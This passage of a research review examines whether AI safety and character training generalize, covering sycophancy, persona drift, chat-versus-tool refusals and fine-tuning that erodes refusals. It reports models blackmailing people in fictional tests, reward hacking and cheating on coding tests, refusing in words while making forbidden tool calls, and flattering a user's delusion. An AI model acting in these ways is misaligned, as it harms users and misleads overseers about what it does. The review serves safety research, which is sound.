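| Training | Influence of users' wrong suggestions (untrained = 1) | Harmful requests granted | Distress in responses, from 0 to 10 | Added compliance when an attacker begins the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy, MLP version | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
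| Jailbreaks, output version | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Distress, output version | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Jailbreak training reduced sycophancy by more than half. Gautam and colleagues suggest this is because sycophancy and falling for jailbreaks both involve yielding to a confident but misleading prompt. This is plausible, but the training didn't reduce the number of harmful requests the model granted, so it's unclear what the model had learned to resist. Distress training taught the model to stay calm and keep helping, which is the right response to an impatient user, but this habit also made it much more willing to grant harmful requests.

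### Deciding which changes should not matter

Someone has to decide which changes a model should ignore, and training can't reveal a bad decision. For example, a model should ignore a user's opinion about the answer to a sum but not a penicillin allergy mentioned in a question about antibiotics, even though both are personal remarks added to a plain question. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) states a similar objection in its title.

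Some changes to a prompt should affect the manner of a response but not its substance. If the user with the poem adds that it is about a friend who has died, the model should give the same verdict more gently. The output version would train the model to repeat its original answer word for word, so the model would lose some of its tact along with any tendency to flatter. Pres and colleagues' framework allows a looser rule, under which two responses count as consistent if they agree on the facts. Such a rule would be better for training honesty without fixing a style, though it needs a reliable way to judge agreement.

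### Making a wrong answer consistent

A model that answers "yes" to every question is perfectly consistent but often wrong, so Pres and colleagues recommend combining a consistency loss with an ordinary loss based on correct answers or rewards. Irpan and colleagues took a simpler precaution in their jailbreak training and used only prompts that the model already handled safely in plain form.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that start with bad behavior. They gave open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods. The table shows the average change in how often the fault appeared with the activation and output versions. Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored.

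| Fault | Activation version | Output version |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reliance on an incidental cue in restaurant reviews | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

The first two faults became much rarer, but sycophancy increased. Of the four changes in the last two rows, only the activation version's effect on sycophancy was statistically reliable. Across all the methods, however, only about a quarter of the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Reward hacking varied widely from one response to the next, whereas sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise.

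Uniform responses had made the models sycophantic. Africa and Mani had trained them on problems in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The user was always right, and the model always confirmed the answer. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too, because checking the answer and simply agreeing with it led to the same response in every training example.

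This is compatible with the results on Gemini. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered plain questions well, so consistency training spread good behavior, while Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on the prompts that supplied the targets. Among Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base models but had almost no effect on those already trained as assistants.

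One of the seven methods kept a model's answer for training only if it agreed with an answer the model gave in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning or structured data. This reduced emergent misalignment in 76% of runs. But training models on their own most probable answers, without comparing formats, reduced it in 80%, so agreement across formats probably contributed little. The simpler training left sycophancy almost unchanged. Africa and Mani advise developers to correct stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and to test for them again afterwards.

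## Whether the behavior lasts in long conversations, agentic tasks and later training

After release, a model will have conversations much longer than its training examples, and it may work as an agent or go through further fine-tuning. Good behavior can fail in each case because it was only a surface style and never governed the model's choices. It can also fail because it is a disposition tied to the setting where the model learned it, in which case it should return in a similar setting.

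### Drift away from the assistant character

LIMA's trouble with long conversations may have been a lack of competence. A more capable model can follow a conversation without difficulty and still change character along the way. To measure such changes, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and for the ordinary assistant. The main difference among the averages ran from fantastical characters at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, and the assistant lay close to the consultants. The team then defined an axis v and a score a:

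$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}, \qquad a = \langle h, v \rangle$$

The score is high when the model's current activations h resemble those of the ordinary assistant.

Other language models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. All three models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

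The score doesn't translate directly into behavior, so the size of the drift is best judged by its consequences. In another test, the first turn asked a model to play a role and the second asked a harmful question. The further the first response was from the assistant persona, the more often the second response was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel at about the same distance. In one long conversation, a user believed they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience, and their family was worried. Qwen 3 32B told the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

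The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in a response's score, but only 10% of the change in score from the previous response. The models were mostly reacting to what the user had just written, not slowly loosening as the word "drift" suggests. In the formula for traits, this reaction is part of the response to the situation, s(X).

Qwen could also return to behaving like an assistant. When a prompt told it to play a broker of insider information, it consistently gave unethical advice. After a few ordinary how-to questions, its score returned to the normal range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. A disposition tied to the kind of conversation assistants usually have would explain this recovery better than a style of refusing would.

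Lu and colleagues also tested whether the drift causes harm or only accompanies it. They kept the score from falling below a threshold τ while the model wrote:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Activations above the threshold stay as they are. This method reduced harmful responses to prompts that assign a malicious persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, math, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. When the team replayed the conversation about AI sentience with the method applied, Qwen no longer encouraged the user. The drift therefore probably contributes to the harm. These results come from simulated users and three open models that don't use step-by-step reasoning, none of which is a leading model.

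### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a programming agent. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied a real coding session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps by the agent. At 12 points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later work. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully the usual assistant). The team compared these scores J with those after meaningless filler text of the same length, averaged over the set of questions P:

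$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(J_p^{\text{filler}} - J_p^{\text{session}}\right)$$

A positive Δ means the session moved the model away from its usual manner. Δ was at least 0.30 points for 17 of 23 models. Among the models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. A later extension found a Δ of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, almost zero for GPT-6, and a value in between for Claude Fable 5.1.

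The change came early and did not build up. Passages from unrelated sessions and shuffled passages had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be coding work in general rather than anything that happened in a particular session. Condensing the old context, as coding agents do when their context window fills up, made almost no difference.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Across 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of only 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, and judges from five model families disagreed about its direction. The probes also measure how a model presents itself. A model that answers "Python" instead of saying that it has no preferences has changed its manner without becoming less honest or more willing to do harm. However, some models became wordier or ignored an instruction to output only a single command, which can break software that depends on the format.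 A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner, but it nearly dictated the expected answers by telling the model that it had no aesthetic preferences.

A conversation partner can also change how a model talks. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between models on controversial subjects. Two copies of the same model ended up talking in a way typical of that model, whatever the subject. Different models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and pulled its partners toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano adapted easily. Maiya and colleagues tested their trained characters against only one turn of ordinary assistant text, so the high scores are weak evidence of how those characters would hold up in a 20-turn debate.

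### Refusals in chat and in tool calls

In agentic tasks, a model's actions can be compared with its words. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, including one in plain chat and one that gave the model tools, such as one for changing a student's grade or starting a bank transfer. Each tool call was checked against fixed rules for 20 kinds of violation, such as a missing approval. The table shows how often a model made an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat.

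| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal, all system prompts | With a neutral system prompt | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R's rate was low partly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

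The team also compared the models' activations on harmful and harmless requests, as with persona vectors, to find a direction associated with refusal. In four of the five models, activity along this direction fell when tools were available, and in all five, lower activity predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using any tool rather than by making its calls safer.

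This pattern suggests a disposition tied to chat. The models still had some tendency to avoid the harm, since a reminder made unsafe calls rarer in every case, but tools weakened it. However, the versions with tools also named the tools the model was meant to use, so the change in wording may explain some of the difference. The models are also small or old.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a sharper mismatch in six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call in the same interaction. Some of these refusals may be less superficial than they look, because the benchmark scores the text by the model's last message, after the tool calls, and in most of its domains it forbids even opening sensitive records. In some cases, the model may have fetched the data and then withheld it.

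### Claude 4 and the name of the AI

Claude 4's safety data consisted almost entirely of chats, and the model was willing to blackmail people in fictional tests. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behavior by accident, another part of training might have taught it, or the safety training might have left a gap where the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They favor the last explanation. Better safety data and stories about well-behaved AI both reduced the misbehavior, and it declined during reinforcement learning even in a model trained on neither. If reinforcement learning had been teaching blackmail, the rate should have risen.

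On this account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction often does. Claude Sonnet 4's better behavior under its own name supports this, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The name changes neither the tools nor the harm, so it shouldn't affect how a well-behaved agent acts, but here it did. The character view can explain why, because training that improves a character called Claude need not improve every AI the model can portray. For a developer, this is the practical problem described in the invariance view, since good behavior depended on a feature that the training data had probably kept constant.

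The effects of training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios also did not fully carry over to unfamiliar situations. Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader training in values, behaved much better in those situations. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. Kutasov and colleagues add that training on the test scenarios is risky because the tests then stop revealing a problem that is still there.

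### Questionnaires about hypothetical behavior

Developers often study a model's values by describing a situation and asking what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers are poor evidence of how the model would act as an agent. Inferring behavior from them assumes that answers to a description carry over to the same model working with tools, and that behavior in some situations carries over to others.

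They dispute the first assumption by comparing what a model sees in a questionnaire with what it sees as an agent. A questionnaire might state in a few lines that the model will be replaced tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and that it must answer yes or no. An agent in the same situation at a company would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to infer that the upgrade means its replacement, and it could respond with any action its tools allow. The agent also acts over many steps and sees the results, and its internal processing may differ. *EigenBench*, the source of the earlier figures on persona prompts, is among the questionnaires they criticize.

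The argument shows that the inference needs evidence, not that it always fails. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the matter an open empirical question, and they see a similar weakness in alignment training that consists of such text exchanges. The experimental results are mixed. Refusals learned in chat carried over poorly to tool calls, but training on Anthropic's chats about ethical dilemmas made an agent much less likely to commit blackmail.

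### Reinforcement learning that supports or opposes the character

Models usually receive more training after character training. To test whether the effects of character training last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were trained first on documents about the constitution, then on either generic data, examples of harmless behavior, or answers about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The benefits of the documents and the better examples lasted, and alignment continued to improve. This is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one because the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behavior.

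In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a hard test of whether behavior lasts through later training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation, and then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

One experiment rewarded versions of gpt-oss-20b with and without character training for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, compared with 60% for the versions with character training. After 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. The delay may have little to do with values, since a version whose constitution left out the rule against harm showed about the same delay.

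The character training still affected the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. But the rules had almost no remaining effect on what the character-trained models did, so in this setting the constitution had become close to a surface style.

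More of the trained behavior survived in other settings. The second experiment trained the models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating on the tests. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of new coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. But they still cheated less than the original on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by how many words like "grateful" it contained. After the training on disguised harmful requests, the character-trained models lied hardly more than before, while the original model lied more. The opposing rewards seem to have replaced the trained behavior mainly in the settings where they applied and in similar ones. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments, where nothing rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

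Some evidence suggests that a character can also limit how far the effects of bad training spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a model was trained to have beneficial traits and then trained on bad health advice. Its score on a professional health benchmark fell by 0.30, but its scores on three broader measures of alignment fell by only 0.07 to 0.16. The comparison model had not received an equal amount of reinforcement learning, so the traits themselves may not explain the limited spread.

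### Harmless data that erode refusals

Later training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused nearly all harmful requests on 100 harmless examples. Up to 85.7% of harmful requests then succeeded, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples weakened refusals about as much as those that conflicted most with the safety training.

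To find out what had happened to the refusals, the team read the scores z that each layer ℓ would give to possible first words if it were the last layer. They compared the strongest word of refusal, from a set R, with the strongest word of compliance, from a set C:

$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(x)_t - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(x)_t$$

In the safe model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the later layers, and the model refused. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose across layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. The fine-tuned models apparently still detected that the request was harmful. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase cut successful attacks by 50% without any training.

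Easy recovery could mean that a deeper disposition was only suppressed, or equally that a shallow habit is quick to relearn. The speed of the loss favors the second explanation. The model's ability to recognize harm seems robust, but turning that recognition into a refusal depends on a small part of the network near the output. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response.

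Further training may weaken broader values more slowly than refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes models that were exposed to their intended values from the start of pretraining. After further training on 60,000 chemistry texts, these models scored lower on tests of values but still scored higher than models that had learned the values later. They had no such advantage in refusing. The attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models, but mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry texts kept it at about 2%.

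The timing of the harmless data matters too. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that general data wore away a trained trait when it was added afterwards, but not when it was mixed in from the start. These results come from separate runs, so only their direction is comparable. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern with a bad trait, misalignment, which harmless chats removed much better when added afterwards than when mixed in. Good and bad traits may therefore be equally vulnerable to later training.

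The content of the later training data also affects whether a behavior lasts, though no one can yet predict how. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training for helpfulness weakened an 8-billion-parameter model's compassion for animals, while training on code preserved it. By contrast, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool-using agents kept most of their safety gains after a later round of helpfulness training. The difference may exist because being helpful rarely requires an agent to do something unsafe but may often require an assistant to help with a meat recipe without comment, though neither study tests this explanation.

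### Steadier answers and weaker personas

Much of the later training in current models rewards answers that a program can check, as in math. Such rewards ignore manner, but they can still change it. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, explain this with a simplified model in which each response has a style s, such as a kindergartener's or a mathematician's. Training changes the probability of a style on problem x according to

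$$\pi^*(s \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s, x)\big]$$

where π_ref is the model before training, μ is the chance that the style leads to a correct answer, and a smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose e^(1/β) is 10. A style that succeeds 80% of the time then has its weight multiplied by 8.2, and one that succeeds 20% of the time by only 2.8. The kindergartener loses ground because a kindergartener is bad at math.

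Oh and colleagues measured stability by giving a model 16 personas and dividing its lowest accuracy by its highest. A score of 1 means the persona makes no difference to accuracy. They trained copies of one model in several ways on math problems. The table shows how the copies did on a harder math test and, in the last column, how consistently they stayed in character during role-play.

| Training | Average accuracy | Stability across personas | Consistency in role-play |
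|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 0.62 | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.6% | 0.81 | 2.53 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 46.8% | 0.68 | 3.06 |
| The same rewards, with varied personas in the prompts | 47.1% | 0.82 | 3.41 |

Rewarding correct answers made performance somewhat steadier and role-play slightly worse. Supervised fine-tuning changed both more but reduced accuracy. Varying the personas during training improved both stability and role-play. In that version, the reward required only that answers be correct across personas, so the model could learn to give the same answer in any character while still following the prompt for how the character talked.

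## How transfer can be measured and predicted

Most of the experiments so far measured how often a behavior appears in a new setting. These rates are hard to compare, because a model that has learned a behavior more thoroughly usually shows more of it elsewhere. If training on one dataset leads to 30% misaligned answers on new topics and training on another leads to 10%, the model may simply have learned the behavior less well from the second. A good measure of transfer has to account for how well the model learned the behavior on its training topics.

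### A line between two rates

Mukherjee and colleagues use such a measure. They first compute a *persona elicitation rate*, the share of a model's responses in one domain that a judge model classifies as showing the trained persona. They then apply the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2, so the transform stretches the ends of the scale. After this step, the rate in a new domain is roughly a straight-line function of the rate in the training domain:

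$$\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(\hat p_{\text{training}})$$

The slope β is the change in the new domain for each unit of change in the training domain, and α is the intercept. Earlier researchers found a similar linear relationship between classifiers' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on unfamiliar data, which they called "accuracy on the line".

The earlier formula for traits suggests what the slope might mean. Suppose a response shows the persona whenever τ + s_d + ε is above zero, where s_d is the effect of domain d and ε is noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. The transformed rate in that domain is then τ + s_d. If training raises the general level τ by g, and raises s by a further l in the training domain only, the slope is

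$$\beta = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

A slope of 1 would mean that everything the model learned carried over to the new domain, and a slope of 0 would mean that nothing did. This interpretation goes beyond the study and can't explain the occasional slopes above 1.

### Fitting the line and predicting new models

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including one non-transformer, Falcon Mamba. Each training set covered a single domain, which for the unsafe persona was medicine or extreme sports. One response tells a beginner to start skateboard tricks on stair sets, "the bigger the better", and to skip protective gear. The team tested the unsafe persona on the other domain and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social advice. For the sycophantic persona, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sports.

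The default training set had 2,048 examples. The team varied the learning rate by a factor of a million, so some copies hardly changed and others learned the persona thoroughly. For the largest model, they also varied settings such as the number of examples and the length of training. The main analysis covered 14 pairs of training and test domains, and a single line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit.

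To test how well the lines predict new results, the team fitted each line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the held-out model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. Olmo 3 was one of the exceptions, with a slope of 0.16 when it trained on extreme sports and answered medical questions, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

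To see what a line implies, take a model trained on bad medical advice and tested on home repairs. The slope for this pair was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the team judged the responses. Let the slope be 0.6, and assume an intercept of −0.5 for illustration. If 80% of the model's medical answers are unsafe, the conversion has three steps:

1. Transform the medical rate: Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84.
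2. Apply the line: −0.5 + 0.6 × 0.84 ≈ 0.
3. Convert back to a percentage: Φ(0) = 50%.

The line therefore predicts unsafe answers to about half of the repair questions. It predicts 69% for a medical rate of 95% and 31% for a medical rate of 50%. A developer who used weaker training to lower the repair rate to 31% would also lose much of what the training was meant to teach.

### Which layers learn

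Two common ways to restrain fine-tuning had little effect on the slope. Weight decay keeps the model's weights small, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows only simple changes to each weight matrix. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical advice, neither changed the slope in any test domain by more than 0.13. They mostly affected how far a model moved along the line, so when they reduced transfer, they also reduced learning.

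The choice of layers mattered more. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. In the medicine and home repairs example, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last three layers gave a shallower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice. In the large Qwen model, training them typically gave a slope 0.28 lower than training the whole model.

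A shallower slope can mean more transfer when the medical rate is low. With the assumed intercept of −0.5 for both lines, a medical rate of 20% gives 15% on the steeper line and 21% on the shallower one, while a medical rate of 95% gives 70% and 54%. The team therefore also compared training runs that had reached nearly the same rate in the training domain. Training the last layers led to less transfer in 63% of these comparisons, with a median difference of only 2 points. Among runs that had learned the persona well, with rates of at least 50%, it led to less transfer in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points.

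Nobody has established why the choice of layers matters more than weight decay or LoRA. Part of the reason is probably that a broad persona takes only a small, simple change, like the constant vector in *Where is the Mind?*, and limits on size and complexity would not rule out such a change. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which the simplest possible LoRA update at one middle layer caused broad misalignment. The last layers come after most of the processing, so updating them may change how the model answers familiar prompts more than how it represents the situation.

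A steering experiment complicates this explanation. When the team added a vector for unsafe advice to the activations instead of training the model, the middle layers had the strongest effect, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. How easily a persona can be switched on at a layer evidently doesn't predict how far it will spread when the model learns it there. The effect of depth in training isn't specific to personas, since it also appeared when the large Qwen model learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, a task the team scored against reference answers.

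For sycophancy, by contrast, the slopes were close to 1 whichever layers the team trained. The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalizes more easily than unsafe advice, but the form of the prompts could also explain the result. In both of the sample training prompts, users give their first name and then say "I believe that", followed by a bad idea. If the test prompts have the same form, they contain the same cue for agreeing despite the new topic.

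### What the lines leave out

This study doesn't show whether varied prompts widen transfer, the central question about the recipe, because every training set covered only one domain. If the invariance view is right, adding domains should bring the slopes closer to 1. A simple extension of the method could test this.

All the domains also consist of advice questions, so the lines describe transfer between topics and provide no evidence about tool use or long conversations. The rates depend on the judge as well. Under the team's own criteria, 25.4% of about 547,000 responses counted as unsafe, while only 4.3% counted as misaligned under the stricter criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment. The lines and the effect of the layers appeared under both sets of criteria, but much of what spread may have been careless advice rather than open malice.

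### Tests that share the training data's cues

A more general objection to any test that produces such a line is that a model can do well on both sets of data by relying on the same misleading cue. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates this with a model trained to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients in the training images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. If most patients with collapsed lungs at another hospital had tubes too, the model would also do well on that hospital's images and could still miss untreated patients.

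*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a test can reveal reliance on incidental cues, and accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that the link between the cue and the answer must reverse in the test data or become weak enough relative to the noise. The colored digits meet this requirement because relying on color helps a network in training but hurts it in the test. Salaudeen and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model ignores such cues.

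The converse doesn't hold, because a linear relationship can also fail for other reasons. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that a positive relationship can turn negative when the training data contain both an incidental cue and enough wrong labels. The relationship stayed positive when few labels were wrong.

Even when a benchmark contains the right test cases, its average score can hide how models perform on them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models on each of several tasks. They recorded which unfamiliar examples each model got right, then searched for a subset on which the models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Across models, accuracy on familiar chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on 71,433 X-rays from a new source,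 but −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of 55,000 of them. When models classified online comments as toxic or not, such a subset made up about half of the test data.

Searching for subsets with a negative correlation invites suspicions of cherry-picking, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most difficult examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. But the subsets varied in size, and in a test of object recognition across photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

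Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets can be a poor guide to whether a language model relies on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked popular question-answering models by their accuracy on such datasets and by how little they relied on known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that appears near the question's words in the passage. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.75 when accuracy was measured on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. It was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions, compared with 0.70 for ordinary test questions from the training dataset. Part of the reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on the supposedly unfamiliar datasets, most learned to rely on the same ones.

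These studies measure accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to personas. Medical and home repair questions are both single-turn requests for advice, so a model whose unsafe persona depended on that format would still produce a neat line between them. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mixture of insecure code and chat would look well-behaved on a line between two kinds of ordinary question, because neither kind contains the coding cue. A line can support a claim about a general disposition only if some of the test prompts lack the features that all the training prompts shared.

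### Predicting which values change together

The probit line predicts how one trait will spread across topics once researchers have trained enough models to fit the line. Liu and colleagues tried to predict, before any training, how teaching a model one value would affect its other values. Their supervised fine-tuning data closely followed the recipe of varied prompts and uniform responses. For each of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, they generated 5,000 prompts from relevant domains and kept only responses that followed the value. They also tried preference training, with 4,000 pairs of responses per value. Public preference data covered only 49 of the values well enough, so they compared the methods by training on those 49 and testing on all 66.

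The tests consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A language model scored how well each action fitted a value, and the average gave the model a score between 0 and 1 for that value. If a is the score for value v₂ before training on value v₁, and a′ is the score afterward, the transfer from v₁ to v₂ is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

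For example, suppose a model scores 0.60 on honesty before training on kindness and 0.70 after. It has closed a quarter of the gap between 0.60 and a perfect score of 1, so G is 0.25. If its score fell to 0.45 instead, G would be −0.25. Calculating G for every pair of values gives a matrix with 49 rows and 66 columns.

Training on a value consistently moved the models toward that value in these conflicts. This is evidence against the style view because the scenarios require a choice between two actions. However, a language model scored the answers, so the scores could partly reflect how the answers were written.

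To predict the matrix, Liu and colleagues had the base model write responses for and against each value, then represented the value by the difference in the model's activations between the two sets, much as with persona vectors. Two values count as similar if their representations point in similar directions. This similarity had the 0.45 correlation with transfer mentioned earlier, compared with 0.05 for written descriptions. No measure of this type could exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer isn't always. For instance, training on honesty might strengthen fairness more than training on fairness strengthens honesty.

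A correlation of 0.45 is too low to reliably predict how any one pair of values will interact, but it could help a developer decide which side effects to test for first. The similarities were consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so measurements on a small model may be informative about a larger one.

The same measure also helped predict how well a set of values would last. Liu and colleagues trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a response that violated the trained values into each conversation and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models returned more consistently when the values in their set had more similar activations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not reliably related to how consistently models returned. Uniform values may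 therefore be more durable when the model already represents them as belonging together, as the character view would predict.

### A test that would separate the three views

Neither study varied the prompts and the responses independently. An experiment that did so could use candor about bad news as its trait. It would need four training sets of equal size, in which every response is candid:

| | One manner | Several manners |
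|---|---|---|
| **Chats only** | Courteous answers to chats on many topics | Blunt, warm or tabular answers to the same chats |
| **Several settings** | Courteous answers in chats, emails and tasks with tools | Blunt, warm or tabular answers in all these settings |

About half of the examples should contain good news, so that a model can't succeed by disappointing everyone. The stakes should be low throughout.

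Testing would start from ordinary chats on new topics and change one thing at a time. The tester can change the style by allowing only a yes or a no, or change the setting by having the model discover the problem while using tools and then write a report. To raise the stakes, the tester keeps the chat format but gives the model a reason not to be candid, for example by having it advise a customer whose large order depends on the answer. In each prompt that calls for bad news, the tester plants a specific fault, and the scorer checks only whether the response reveals it. Other prompts contain no fault, to catch models that invent one.

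The percentages below are invented to show the pattern each view predicts. Each is the share of planted faults that the model reveals after fine-tuning, assuming it revealed 40% in every test beforehand.

| Training data | Test | Style view | Character view | Invariance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats, one manner | New topic only | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Chats, one manner | Style changed | 40% | 85% | 40% |
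| Chats, one manner | Setting changed | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Chats, one manner | Stakes raised | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| Chats, several manners | Style changed | 40% | 85% | 85% |
| Several settings, one manner | Setting changed | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Several settings, several manners | Stakes raised | 40% | 80% | 40% |

On the style view, candor may improve somewhat wherever the trained layout appears, because a layout with a place for a verdict makes the verdict harder to leave out. Candor should disappear when the layout does. On the character view, it should stay high in every row. The last column shows the predictions of a strict version of the invariance view, in which behavior returns to its old level whenever something that training kept constant changes. A looser version would make no prediction in those cases.

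The tool task best distinguishes the character view from the invariance view when it is given to models trained only on chats. The yes-or-no test, given after training on several manners, best distinguishes the style view from the other two. If a model stays candid when the stakes rise but not when the layout is removed, that would be hard to explain except by the style view.

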